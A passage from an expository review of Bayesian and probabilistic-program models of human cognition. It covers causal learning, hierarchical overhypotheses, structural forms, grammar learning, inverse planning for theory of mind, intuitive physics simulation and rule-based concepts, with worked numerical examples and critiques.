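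People also violate the causal Markov condition. In 2014 Bob Rehder told participants that one variable caused a second, which caused a third. Even with the second variable fixed, they thought the third more likely when the first was present. One explanation is that people add causes that the experimenter left out. Park and Sloman gave participants several examples of one cause with two effects. In one example, people living in Africa wear sunglasses and long sleeves, both because of the intense sunlight. In another version, they wear the long sleeves to protect against malaria. Across the examples, when the two effects shared a mechanism, learning that one was absent lowered the average estimate of the other's probability from 76% to 67%. When the mechanisms were different, the estimate fell only from 75% to 72%. The larger drop for a shared mechanism makes sense if people assume that a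 mechanism can vary, as sunlight does from place to place. But violations also occur with abstract variables, where people have no such knowledge, and Ambuehl and colleagues know of no account that is widely thought to explain them all. They find that explaining away is also usually weaker than it should be, and sometimes absent.

Some people see causes where there are none. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients who took a drug recovered, and so did 16 of 20 who did not. The recovery rate is 80% in both groups, and in the simplified comparison the data favour no link by about 4 to 1. Yet people typically conclude that the drug works. Bayesian inference can explain this if they start with low expectations of recovery, because the larger group raises their estimate more. Someone who begins as if they had already seen five recoveries among ten patients in each group would estimate a recovery rate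 of 77% with the drug and 70% without it. A 2026 study by Ng and colleagues found instead that participants spontaneously assumed the untreated patients had stronger immunity or milder illness. This assumption reconciles the equal rates with a belief in the drug, but it also shows how easily people can protect such a belief by adding causes to the graph.

People's success at finding a whole causal graph varies widely. In one study, participants who could intervene as they liked chose the correct three-variable graph from two options 87% of the time. In another, participants who watched 50 cases without intervening did no better than chance at choosing among five options. Ambuehl and colleagues note that few studies of causal learning have tested the Bayesian Occam's razor directly. One common error counts against it. People who learn about a chain often add a direct arrow from its first variable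 to its last, an unnecessary link that the razor should remove. They may be judging one link at a time instead of comparing whole graphs.

People learn causes better when they can intervene, when they know the order of events, when causes are reliable, and when they already know something about the kind of system involved. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Theory-Based Causal Induction*, represent this prior knowledge of the system as a general theory that determines which causal graphs a learner considers.

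## Learning the form of the structure itself

Each of the models so far was given part of the structure in advance. Xu and Tenenbaum gave their word learner a tree of categories, and the blicket models assumed that blocks activate the machine, not the reverse. If people learn such assumptions, a theory of learning has to explain how. In a hierarchical Bayesian model, higher levels assign probabilities to hypotheses at lower levels, so the learner infers the priors as well.

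### Goodman's bags of marbles

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the basic inference in 1955. Someone empties several bags from a stack and finds that some held only black marbles and others only white ones. They then draw a single black marble from a new bag. One marble is normally weak evidence about a whole bag, but here it is a good reason to think the rest are black too. Goodman called the belief that each bag has only one colour an overhypothesis, which determines which hypotheses about the next bag are worth considering.

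*Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) turned this into a three-level model. The lowest level is the mix of colours in each bag. The middle level describes the whole stack with two numbers, the average proportion of black marbles (β) and how mixed the individual bags are (α). When α is close to zero, almost every bag has a single colour, and when α is large, every bag has roughly the same mix as the stack. The top level is a fixed prior over α and β.

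Suppose that k of the n marbles drawn from a bag are black. For given values of α and β, the probability that the next one is black is

(k + αβ) / (n + α)

The average for the stack therefore counts as much as α marbles drawn from the bag itself. If half the marbles in the stack are black and the first marble drawn from a new bag is black, the probability that the next one from that bag is also black is 0.95 when α is 0.1, but only 0.55 when α is 10.

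The learner can estimate α from the other bags before drawing from the new one. Two marbles from the same bag match with probability 0.95 if α is 0.1 and 0.55 if α is 10, so each matching pair favours the smaller value by 1.75 to 1. Ten bags that each yield a matching pair favour it by about 270 to 1.

People make similar inferences. In 1983 Richard Nisbett and colleagues asked participants to imagine meeting a brown-skinned, obese man from an unfamiliar tribe on a Pacific island. Participants estimated that almost everyone in the tribe had brown skin but that far fewer were obese. Many explained that skin colour is uniform within a tribe and weight is not. Kemp and colleagues gave their model data on 20 invented tribes with this pattern, and its estimates differed in the same way. Given one brown-skinned person from a new tribe, the model's expected proportion of brown-skinned members was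 0.99. For a version that could not learn α and β, it was 0.75, whatever the other tribes were like.

### How children learn to generalize by shape

By the age of two, children usually extend a new object name to things of the same shape and give less weight to colour and texture. Linda Smith and colleagues showed in 2002 that training can produce this shape bias early. Over eight weeks, they taught 17-month-olds names for four kinds of object, using two examples of each. The two "zups", for instance, had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture.

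The children then saw an object and chose which of three others had the same name. When the object was of a kind they had learned, they picked the one with the same shape 88% of the time. When it was of a new kind, they did so 70% of the time. In a second experiment, the figures were 66% for learned kinds and 65% for new ones. Guessing would give 33%. Children do not normally pass the test with new kinds even at 19 months. The trained children also learned more names for objects outside the laboratory.

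In the model, categories replace bags and shapes replace colours. Trained on a similar set of eight objects, it also gave the matching shape a higher probability in both tests, by a slightly larger margin for familiar kinds. The model explains why so little training is enough, since every pair of zups is evidence about categories in general. It also predicts that the best way to teach a general rule with 64 marbles is to draw two from each of 32 bags. Drawing 32 from each of two bags reveals a lot about those bags but little about the rest of the stack. Drawing one from each of 64 bags gives no information about whether colours are mixed within a bag.

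One of Smith's results goes against the model. Some children had the same training without names, hearing only phrases such as "here is one, here is another". They later matched familiar kinds by shape, but not new kinds. The model should learn equally well with or without names, as long as it knows which objects belong together. Kemp and colleagues suggest that these children may not have realized that each pair formed a category. Smith thinks the bias comes from attending to shape when naming things, which explains the result more directly.

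### Learning how many kinds there are

A shape bias works for cups but not for sand. Before age three, children seem to know that solid objects with the same name tend to share a shape, and that portions of a substance tend to share a colour. The model therefore needs separate values of α and β for each broad kind of thing, and it should infer how many kinds there are.

Kemp and colleagues handle this with the Chinese restaurant process, which takes its name from an imaginary restaurant with unlimited tables, where new customers tend to join the fuller ones. Each new item joins an existing category with a probability proportional to the category's size, and starts a new one with a probability proportional to a constant. That constant is usually written α, but γ avoids confusion with the marbles. If there are already n items, and category a has n_a of them, then

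P(join category a) = n_a / (n + γ)

P(start a new category) = γ / (n + γ)

If γ = 1 and the two existing categories contain 3 items and 1 item, the next item joins the larger category with probability 3/5, the smaller one with probability 1/5, and starts a new category with probability 1/5.

These are only the prior probabilities. Suppose that the item's features have a likelihood of 0.02 in the larger category, 0.2 in the smaller one and 0.05 in a new one. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling gives posteriors of 0.19, 0.65 and 0.16, so the item probably belongs in the smaller category. New categories become rarer as items accumulate, but never impossible. With γ = 1, a thousand items would fall into seven or eight categories on average under the prior alone. Statisticians call such models nonparametric because the number of categories can grow with the data.

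Kemp and colleagues trained the extended model on two categories of solid objects and two of non-solid substances, again with two examples per category. The model sorted the categories into two kinds, then generalized by shape for a new solid and by material for a new substance. The evidence from children is mixed. Larissa Samuelson tried to teach one group of children a shape bias and another a material bias, but only the first group learned the bias. Susan Jones and Smith, however, found that young children could learn two rules at once, generalizing by shape and texture for things with eyes and by shape alone for things without.

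### Trees, chains and rings

Sorting things into groups is only one way to organize them. Biologists arrange species in a tree, and Mendeleev arranged the chemical elements in a repeating table. In 2008 Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum published a model that chooses among such forms. It has three levels: the data D, a structure S, which is a particular graph connecting the objects, and a form F, such as a tree or a ring. Bayes' rule gives

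P(S, F | D) ∝ P(D | S) × P(S | F) × P(F)

The likelihood P(D|S) is high when neighbours in the graph have similar features. In the simplest version, each feature's probability is proportional to e^(−c/2), where c is the sum of the squared differences between neighbours. Along the chain robin, finch, salmon, trout, the feature "has wings" (coded as 1 or 0) changes once, so c is 1. Along the chain robin, salmon, finch, trout, it changes three times, so c is 3. This feature therefore favours the first chain by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Ten features that separate the birds from the fish favour it by about 22,000 to 1.

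The prior P(S|F) is zero for any graph S that does not have the form F. Among graphs that do, it favours those with fewer nodes, and each node can hold several similar objects. P(F) is the same for every form, but P(S|F) still produces a preference for simpler forms, as Keith Holyoak (2008) explains in *Induction as model selection*. This preference is another case of the Bayesian Occam's razor. Every chain is a special case of a grid, so there are more possible grids than chains for the same objects, and each grid gets a smaller share of the prior than each chain does.

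Each basic form has a graph grammar, a rule for growing graphs by splitting one node into two:

- For separate clusters, the two new nodes have no link between them.
- For a chain, they have a link. One takes over the old node's neighbour on the left and the other takes over its neighbour on the right.
- For a ring, the same rule applies to a closed loop.
- For a tree, both new nodes hang from a branching point that holds no objects.

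Combining two chains makes a grid, and combining a chain with a ring makes a cylinder.

The program searches each form separately. It starts with all the objects in one node, tries different splits and keeps the one that most improves the posterior. When no further change helps, it compares the best graphs of the different forms. This search can miss the best answer, and it is a way of computing the model's predictions rather than a theory of how people search. The table gives the results that Tenenbaum and colleagues present.

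| Objects | Data | Form found |
|---|---|---|
| 33 animals | 102 features, such as having lungs | Tree |
| 13 US Supreme Court justices | Votes in 1,596 cases | Chain from liberal to conservative |
| 14 colours | People's ratings of how similar they look | Ring |
| Cities around the world | Distances on the globe | Cylinder, resembling latitude and longitude |
| Computer-generated faces | Differences between the images | Grid of race and masculinity |

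These results show that Bayesian inference can find a sensible form without knowing it in advance. They don't test whether people do the same, because only the colour ratings were psychological judgments, and the model used those as data. Holyoak asks in whose mind, if anyone's, such a structure exists. For example, the model found a dominance order in a troop of monkeys. Primatologists clearly have that order in mind, but he doubts that the monkeys do.

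The closest link to child development is that the structure the model infers for the animals changes from separate clusters to a tree as it is given more features. Children's categories develop in the same order, possibly for the same reason, but much else about children changes over the same period.

### Do people reason with trees and maps?

Better evidence comes from property induction, in which people learn that some things have an unfamiliar property and judge whether others have it too. In experiments by Daniel Osherson and colleagues, participants ranked arguments such as "Cows and chimps require biotin for hemoglobin synthesis, therefore horses do". Kemp and Tenenbaum ran a similar task about kinds of Native American artifact buried under US cities.

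*The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation* (Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum, 2018) compared several models with both sets of rankings. The table shows the correlations.

| Conclusion of the argument | Tree | Two-dimensional map | Sparse graph | Similarities alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| All mammals | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Minneapolis | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
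| Houston | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| All large US cities | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The tree did better than the map for mammals, and the map did much better for cities. This suggests that people organize the two domains differently. But the researchers chose the forms, so the comparison does not test how people discover them. For cities, the similarities alone did better than any structure, probably because they came from maps participants drew.

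The sparse graph comes from a model that has no list of forms. Its hypotheses are all possible graphs, and its prior is proportional to e^(−b × number of links). With b set to 6, the usual value, a new link has to make the data about 400 times as probable to be worth adding. This preference for fewer links was enough to produce an exact ring for the colours and something close to a chain for the justices. For the animals it produced a rough tree with a few extra links, which let whales and dolphins be near both the other mammals and the fish. The model can also represent domains with no neat form. Given the votes of 98 US senators, it found two densely connected parties, joined only through one moderate Democrat and two moderate Republicans.

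For mammals, the sparse graph predicted people's rankings about as well as the tree did. When Lake and colleagues reduced b to 1, the graph became a tangle with no obvious form, but the correlations were still 0.94 for horses and 0.87 for all mammals. So a tree is sufficient but not necessary to explain these judgments.

Most domains also need more than one structure. If bears have a certain kind of bone, moose probably have it too, but if bears have a certain disease, salmon may be more likely than moose to have it, because bears eat salmon. *Structured Statistical Models of Inductive Reasoning* (Kemp and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses a different structure for each kind of property. If cheetahs have an enzyme, the model predicts that lions are the most likely to share it. Giraffes are the most likely to be heavy enough to set off a trap that cheetahs can set off, and hyenas, which are higher in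 the food web, are the most likely to carry a disease that cheetahs carry. Later nonparametric models can sort properties into groups and organize the same objects differently for each group.

### Structure that emerges in networks

Connectionists, who model the mind with networks of simple connected units, doubt that the mind contains explicit trees. In 2004 Timothy Rogers and James McClelland described a network that learned facts such as that a canary can fly. Nothing in its design favoured a tree, but its internal representations of living things separated hierarchically, first plants from animals and then birds from mammals. On this view, a tree is the researcher's approximate description of what the network has learned. McClelland and colleagues also objected that real domains seldom fit any of Kemp and Tenenbaum's forms exactly. The sparse-graph model is partly a concession to this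 objection.

Eliana Colunga and Smith built a network that learned to generalize names by shape for solids and by material for non-solids, much as the hierarchical model does. Kemp and colleagues reply that their model describes the problem the learner is solving, whereas the network offers a possible mechanism. They also object that the network uses the similarity of its representations of two things to determine whether they share a category, because similarity and category membership do not always match.

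A stronger argument for explicit structure is that people can use direct statements about it. Someone who hears that a dolphin is a mammal and not a fish can correct their beliefs at once. In a tree, this means moving one branch, but it is harder to see how a network that learns gradually from individual facts could use the statement. People can also recognize that a structure is a ring or a tree and apply that form elsewhere. The sparse-graph model does not explain this either, because it can produce a ring without identifying it as one. Lake and colleagues suggest adding a second step that checks the finished graph against definitions of each form. A ring, for example, is a connected graph in which every node has exactly two links.

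### Why general knowledge can come first

Hierarchical models can learn abstract knowledge before they have mastered many specific cases. Tenenbaum and colleagues describe a simulation with 16 variables, of which six are diseases and ten are symptoms. The learner sees which of them each patient has and must work out which cause which. There are about 10⁴⁶ possible causal graphs. If links can run only from diseases to symptoms, the number falls to about 10²³, and if the learner also knows which variables are diseases, it falls to about 10¹⁸.

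They compared a learner that treats each link separately with one that also infers classes of variables and patterns in how those classes are linked. The second learner uses the Chinese restaurant process, so it does not need the number of classes to be specified in advance.

| Patients | Without classes | With classes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Finds almost none of the links | Finds the two classes and the direction of the links, but is unsure which disease causes which symptom |
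| 80 | Finds links, including false ones | Finds almost the exact graph |
| 1,000 | Finds the exact graph | |

A learner that also infers classes of variables has more to work out but needs less data. Data from twenty patients provide little evidence about any one link. But every possible link is relevant to whether one class causes the other, so weak evidence about many links adds up to strong evidence about the classes. Once the learner knows the classes, it can ignore most of the false links. Tenenbaum and colleagues call this the blessing of abstraction.

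In a simpler case from Kemp and colleagues, a learner draws two marbles from each of 32 bags and gets 22 mixed pairs, five black pairs and five white pairs. With β at one half, these draws favour an α of 10 over 0.1 by more than 10¹⁹ to 1, so the learner can be almost certain that bags are mixed. But a bag that gave two black marbles could be anywhere from about 30% to 80% black.

The order of learning depends on the data. With 32 marbles from each of two bags, the same model learns about the individual bags first. The disease simulation also used a world divided into two classes, which is where looking for classes helps most. The simulation does show that abstract knowledge can come early, which matters for understanding child development. Infants seem to distinguish animals from vehicles before they distinguish rabbits from other animals. Children may learn such abstract knowledge faster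 than the details, so it need not be innate, though psychologists often take its early appearance as a sign that it is.

### Learning that sentences have phrases

The best-known argument for innate knowledge comes from language. To turn "The boy is smiling" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front. The correct rule depends on phrases, but a child might conclude that the rule is to move the first "is". In "The boy who is smiling is happy", the phrase "the boy who is smiling" is a unit, so the speaker moves the second "is", which is outside it, to form "Is the boy who is smiling happy?"

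Noam Chomsky argued that children get this right although they may never hear a sentence that would teach them, and concluded that they are born with a disposition to use rules based on phrases. Linguists call this a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. Julie Legate and Charles Yang estimated that such sentences make up between 0.045% and 0.068% of what children hear, or roughly one in 2,000. Three- to five-year-olds nevertheless seem to avoid "Is the boy who smiling is happy?", although a later study found that six- and seven-year-olds occasionally make similar mistakes with other verbs.

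Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011) point out in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles* that the argument shows only that children need some abstract knowledge to choose the right rule. That knowledge need not be innate if children could have learned it first from other sentences.

To find out whether they could, Perfors and colleagues built a model with the same three levels as the model of structural forms: a type of grammar, a specific grammar of that type and the sentences it produces. The data were 21,671 utterances that adults had addressed to a boy called Adam. Replacing each word with its part of speech left 2,336 different sentence patterns. The model compared four types of grammar:

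- Context-free grammars build sentences from phrases, which can contain other phrases.
- Regular grammars build a sentence in one direction, without freely nested phrases.
- A flat grammar is a list of all the patterns.
- A one-state grammar lets any part of speech follow any other.

All four types had the same prior. The flat grammar fit the data perfectly but needed 2,336 rules. The one-state grammar was very simple but assigned most of its probability to nonsense. The context-free grammars best balanced simplicity and fit, and a few hours of conversation were enough to favour them. The best one also produced the correct form of the difficult questions without having seen any. The evidence for phrases came from the language as a whole, so a learner could acquire the general principle before learning every specific rule.

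The result concerns what the data can support, not how children learn. Perfors and colleagues designed many of the grammars by hand, supplied the parts of speech and did not model how a child would find a good grammar. They also removed about 4,000 utterances that were ungrammatical or too complicated, although they expect the complicated ones would have favoured context-free grammars even more.

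Linguists in Chomsky's tradition also object that a child could know that sentences consist of phrases and still form questions by moving the first "is". *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues, 2011) defends the idea that people are born with constraints on which rules a grammar can contain. The model doesn't test how children choose between such rules, because its grammars contain no rules for moving words. Perfors and colleagues acknowledge this simplification. They make a good case that children could learn that language has phrases, but a weaker case that this knowledge explains why children choose rules that depend on phrases.

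### What remains innate

Tenenbaum and colleagues claim that the Bayesian approach moves beyond the choice between innate and learned knowledge. The models show that a learner can acquire several supposedly innate constraints from experience, but each model had some knowledge built in. The model of the shape bias could already recognize an unfamiliar shape as a shape. The model of structural forms had a rule for each form, although Kemp and Tenenbaum showed that a more general grammar could generate these rules. The model that learned grammar could represent nested phrases before it received any data. Kemp and colleagues accept that someone has to supply the top-level prior, and hope to make it simple enough that nobody would object.

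The same pattern holds for more basic concepts. Tenenbaum and colleagues describe a model that learns a general theory of causality, including what distinguishes an intervention from an ordinary event, by comparing a few observations from each of several small causal systems. Whether children learn about causality in this way is an open question. The model starts with a logical language for stating possible laws and with features that might indicate an intervention, so the approach still assumes some innate knowledge. But it lets researchers state exactly how much a learner needs to begin with, and in the cases they have modelled, this is often less than nativists had supposed.

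The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that no theory of this type could explain where new concepts come from. Learning a concept, on the usual account, means forming a hypothesis about what it applies to and testing it against examples. To learn what "horse" means, a child must consider the hypothesis that it applies to horses, which requires already having the concept of a horse. People can therefore learn which of their concepts a word expresses, but they cannot gain concepts they were unable to think with before. In Bayesian terms, a hypothesis missing from the hypothesis space has a prior of zero, and no data can raise its probability above that.

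Kemp and colleagues draw a distinction that helps to answer Fodor, though they do not discuss him. "Hypothesis space" can mean the fixed set of everything a learner could ever come to believe, given any possible experience, or it can mean the set of hypotheses the learner is considering now, which can grow. The Chinese restaurant process, for example, allows for any number of categories from the beginning, but a learner who has seen four items might be using only two.

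A few rules can also define an infinite space without listing its members. Anyone who knows how to write numbers can write 7,341,982, but it would be odd to say they were born with an idea of that number. The lambda calculus, a formal language that the logician Alonzo Church devised in the 1930s, can express any computation by combining a handful of basic operations. A learner who started with something similar could in principle construct both types of grammar that Perfors and colleagues built into their model.

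On this reply, Fodor is right that learning cannot take anyone outside the space they started with, but wrong that the learner already has every concept in that space. Much then depends on whether people can build ordinary concepts from simpler parts. Fodor agreed that they can build some, such as "brown cow", but he thought that most concepts expressed by single words have no parts, because attempts to define such words nearly always fail. A Bayesian does not need strict definitions, since a concept can be a cluster of typical features or a node in a causal graph. But nobody has shown that most human concepts can be built in these ways.

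Defining the space so broadly also makes it harder to search. A child could consider all 19 branches of a tree, but nobody can consider every possible computation. Tenenbaum and colleagues think that intuitive theories of physics and psychology probably require a language this powerful, but admit that it is not at all clear how to constrain learning in such a language.

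## Inferring goals, physical outcomes and rules with probabilistic programs

A causal graph has a fixed number of variables, so a graph of one person choosing where to have a drink has no place for a second person. A more general theory can remove this limit by generating a new graph for each situation, but an ordinary causal graph still can't represent one inference inside another. If Zoe is looking for Ali, for example, where she goes depends on her inference about where he will go, which may depend on his inference about her. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* that a probabilistic program can represent these nested inferences.

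A probabilistic program is a generative model written as a computer program that makes random choices. It can repeat a step for any number of people or objects, and it can contain another program, which is how it represents a belief about a belief. One of Chandra and colleagues' examples goes roughly like this in words:

1. Score each bar by its quality minus its distance from Ali's workplace.
2. Ali picks a bar with a probability proportional to e^score.
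3. Zoe thinks that Ali picks his bar by steps 1 and 2.
4. Zoe scores each bar at ten times the probability that Ali is there, then picks one in the same way as he does.

Suppose Ali scores two bars at 2 and 1. He goes to the first with probability e²/(e² + e), or 0.73. Zoe doesn't know which he chose, but the first bar is worth 7.3 to her and the second 2.7, so she picks the first with probability 0.99. They meet about 73% of the time. Adding a third friend, or letting Ali guess where Zoe will look, takes a few more lines of code.

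### Working backwards from actions to goals

A program that produces actions from goals can also be used to infer goals from actions. Suppose a woman leaving her office is equally likely to be going to the station or the gym. You see her take two steps, each of which has a probability of 0.8 if she is going to the station and 0.3 if she is going to the gym. A program simulates her by picking a goal and then two steps. In 1,000 runs, it would pick each goal about 500 times, and about 320 of the station runs and 45 of the gym runs would produce the steps you saw. Keeping only those runs gives the station a posterior probability of 320/365, or 0.88. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly: 0.64/(0.64 + 0.09).

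*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) derives likelihoods such as 0.8 and 0.3 from a model of how people plan. Every move carries a penalty until the agent reaches its goal, and longer moves carry a larger one. The agent usually makes the move that leads to the lowest total penalty, but sometimes makes a worse one, and a parameter β controls how often. If β is 2, a move that adds one unit to the total penalty is e², or about 7.4, times less probable than the best one. In inverse planning, the observer assumes that others plan this way and uses Bayes' rule to infer their goal from their moves.

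In their first experiment, 16 people watched animations of an alien, shown as a dot, moving around a grid towards one of three marked goals. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each of the 99 animations stopped before the alien arrived, and people rated how likely each goal was. Baker and colleagues compared four models of what people assume:

- The alien has a single goal and keeps it.
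- The alien has one goal at a time but occasionally changes it.
- The alien may pass through one other place, a subgoal, on the way to its final goal.
- The alien is probably heading for whatever it last moved towards. This is a simple rule of thumb that ignores the rest of the path.

In a second experiment, 16 people saw a whole path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point along it. In a third, 23 people saw an alien make up to four trips to the same goal and predicted its route from a new starting point. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's average judgments.

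| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last-move rule does almost as well as the best model in the first experiment because most of the paths pointed clearly to one goal. The evidence against it comes from a few animations in which the alien walked around the wall when it could have gone through the gap. The gap was a shortcut to goal B but not to goal A. Once the alien was past the wall, its latest moves fitted both goals equally well, but people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. They were evidently still taking into account that the alien had earlier made a detour instead of using the better route to B.

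The third experiment involves the Bayesian Occam's razor. An observer can explain any wandering path by adding a subgoal, but subgoals have a low prior probability. People inferred a subgoal from a long detour but not from a single slight one, and they were more confident when the alien passed through the same point from several starting positions. The subgoal model predicted how fast their confidence grew.

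The table makes some of the models look worse than they are. In the second experiment, the models with a constant goal had to give the same answer for every point on a path, so they could not match people's answers when those varied along the path. No single model fits best in every experiment, and Baker and colleagues chose β separately for each one, with best values from 0.5 to 5. The results are therefore better evidence that people expect efficient action than of which kinds of goal they consider. Participants also knew from the instructions that the aliens were intelligent, so the experiments don't show how people decide that a moving dot has goals.

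*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) later extended inverse planning to agents whose goal is to help or obstruct someone else, such as someone trying to get up a hill. Baker and others (2017) modelled how people interpret the actions of a hungry student looking for a food truck. The model inferred which food the student preferred and where the student had expected each truck to be, and it predicted people's judgments of both well.

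### A language for reasoning about minds

The program for the food trucks mixes beliefs and desires with calculations of walking distances and a rule that people can't walk through walls. Chandra and colleagues conclude that it models how people reason about students and food trucks, not theory of mind, the general ability to reason about mental states. They propose that theory of mind is more like a specialised programming language, in which people write a new program for each situation.

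Their example is memo, a language they built with others for researchers. Its basic terms include "knows", "wants", "thinks" and "chooses". Facts about walls or distances come from outside the language. Any general-purpose language could express the same programs, so they think memo is a theory of mind because it excludes programs that make no sense as descriptions of minds.

For example, a modeler using a general probabilistic language can easily write a program for Zoe's search for Ali that scores each pair of choices and adds ten whenever the two are in the same bar. With the two bars above, that program predicts that they will meet 99.995% of the time, as if Zoe could foresee or control what Ali does. Memo does not run a program in which someone's choice depends on a fact that they don't know.

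Chandra and colleagues also use memo to describe how theory of mind develops. In a well-known test, a child discovers that a candy box contains a pencil and has to predict what a friend outside the room will expect to find in it. Three-year-olds typically answer "a pencil". Chandra and colleagues removed "thinks" and "observes" from memo but kept "knows". The closest description of the friend in this reduced language is that the friend knows what is in the box, so the program makes the same mistake as the children. The reduced language can still represent someone whose desires differ from the child's, and children do understand differing desires before they understand false beliefs.

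The candy box result is not evidence for the proposal, because removing "thinks" was meant to produce it. The result about desires is more interesting, since "wants" works without a nested program and "thinks" doesn't, but it depends on how the designers chose to implement the two terms. Chandra and colleagues also report that "knows" appears 87 times in memo's 24 published example models and "thinks" only 43 times. They connect this with evidence that knowledge is a more basic concept than belief, but the count seems to be evidence about programmers rather than children. The proposal lets researchers state exactly how two theories of mind differ, but its support so far comes mostly from worked examples.

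In one of these examples, memo works with a physics engine, the kind of software that simulates moving objects in video games. An observer sees an agent jump over a space hidden from view. Jumping takes more effort than walking, so a sensible agent would jump only if something was in the way, and the program infers that there is a wall. The physics engine calculates which movements would reach the goal, and memo infers from the agent's choice what is in the hidden space.

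### Will the tower fall?

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people predict physical events by running approximate simulations in their heads, much as a game's physics engine does. A game engine divides time into short steps and applies simple rules of motion at each one, which is faster than solving equations and accurate enough for a game. The main difference is that people can't be sure exactly where everything is, so their simulations have to include random variation.

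Thirteen people looked at 60 towers of ten blocks and rated how likely each one was to fall. The model made its predictions in four steps:

1. Shift the blocks by small random amounts, typically a fifth of the length of a block's shorter side.
2. Add a small random force, comparable to a light tap.
3. Simulate what happens under gravity.
4. Repeat this many times and take the average proportion of blocks that fall.

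The predictions correlated at 0.92 with people's average ratings. Without the random variation, the model is an accurate physical simulation of each tower, and the correlation drops to 0.64. Only 66% of people's judgments about whether a tower would fall were correct. People judged one delicately balanced tower to be among the least stable, although it would stand. The noisy model makes the same mistake, because moving almost any block slightly would bring the tower down. Battaglia and colleagues chose the amounts of variation that fitted best, but nearby values worked well too. Practice also made little difference, since ten people who never saw what happened to the towers gave almost the same average answers as those who did.

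The model fits average ratings by running dozens of simulations, but individuals probably run far fewer. Smith, Hamrick and colleagues, in *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, cite estimates of one to six per judgment about a tower. In another task, people predicted whether a ball would go through a hole. They took longer when the outcome was uncertain, as expected if people keep simulating until they are confident, and their response times suggested an average of two to four simulations. A few simulations can often give the same prediction as many. If a tower falls in 80% of simulations, someone who runs three simulations and goes with the majority result will predict a fall 90% of the time.

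The strongest argument for simulation is that one model can answer many questions. The same simulated towers predict people's judgments about which way the blocks will fall, and a similar model predicts which objects people expect to fall off a table if someone bumps it. Rules of thumb based on features such as a tower's height can do well on one of these tasks but not on all. People can also reason backwards. If a tower looks as though it should fall but doesn't, they infer that some blocks are heavier than others. *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* (Bates, Yildirim and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to liquids by treating them as collections of interacting particles. People's predictions about how much water or honey would end up in a bucket were close to the model's.

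### What people do not simulate

In 2020 Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues found that people make an error that straightforward simulation cannot produce. People rated "ball A hits ball B, and ball B ends up in the goal" as more likely than "ball B ends up in the goal". This is a conjunction fallacy, because the probability that two events both happen can't exceed the probability of either one. If ball B ends up in the goal in 40 of 100 simulations, at most 40 simulations can include both that outcome and ball A hitting ball B.

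Smith and colleagues, including Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, reply that people simulate only part of a scene. Someone asked about ball B might leave ball A out of the simulation, so B never reaches the goal. A question that mentions both balls prompts them to include A, which then knocks B in. In 2021 Ilona Bass and colleagues showed that a model of this kind predicts when the fallacy occurs and how large it is. These predictions make the reply a good one, but it also weakens the original theory. If the wording of a question determines which objects people simulate, the probabilities they give for different questions need not be consistent with each other, even if each simulation is accurate.

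People also make mistakes about physics that don't come from leaving objects out. Many think a ball leaving a curved tube will keep curving. When judging whether a beam will balance, people often rely too much on the weights and too little on their distance from the centre. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis point out that a physics engine would not produce this bias. Smith and colleagues attribute such errors to a separate, more abstract kind of reasoning that people use for diagrams and explicit questions. In their best evidence, the same people caught falling objects in a way that fitted accurate simulation but made idiosyncratic errors when they drew the objects' paths in identical situations.

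Having two systems makes the theory harder to test unless researchers can predict which one people will use. People seem more likely to use simulation when a scene is realistic and moving, but they sometimes also simulate when logic is enough. For example, they may simulate the motion of a ball inside a closed box, even though logic shows that it can't reach a target outside. Smith and colleagues consider it an open question how people choose between the two systems.

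A good fit to noisy simulations doesn't rule out other mechanisms either. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* points out that rules could be about as general as simulation if they described physical behaviour that occurs in many situations. The evidence for simulation is strongest where people have to predict motion in detail, and weaker where they could answer from a simple fact, such as that the box is closed.

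### Rules with exceptions

Programs can also represent categories. *A Rational Analysis of Rule-Based Concept Learning*, by Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), treats a category as a logical rule, such as "red and round, or small". A grammar builds the rules by making random choices, so each extra condition makes a rule less probable. To allow for exceptions, the model multiplies the likelihood by e^(−b) for each example the rule misclassifies, where b is larger if the learner thinks exceptions are less likely.

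In 1978, Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer devised a set of nine objects that shows how this works. Each object has four features, such as colour and size, and each feature has two possible values, written as 0 or 1.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| A | 0001, 0101, 0100, 0010, 1000 |
| B | 0011, 1001, 1110, 1111 |

One rule for category A fits all nine examples: the first and third features are both 0, or the second and fourth are. The rule "the first feature is 0" is much shorter but gets two examples wrong, 1000 and 0011. If b is 1, those two exceptions reduce its likelihood by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If each extra condition makes a rule's prior probability ten times lower, the exact rule, which has three more conditions, has a prior a thousand times lower than the short rule's. The short rule is therefore much more probable overall. "The third feature is 0" does equally well,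 with two different exceptions.

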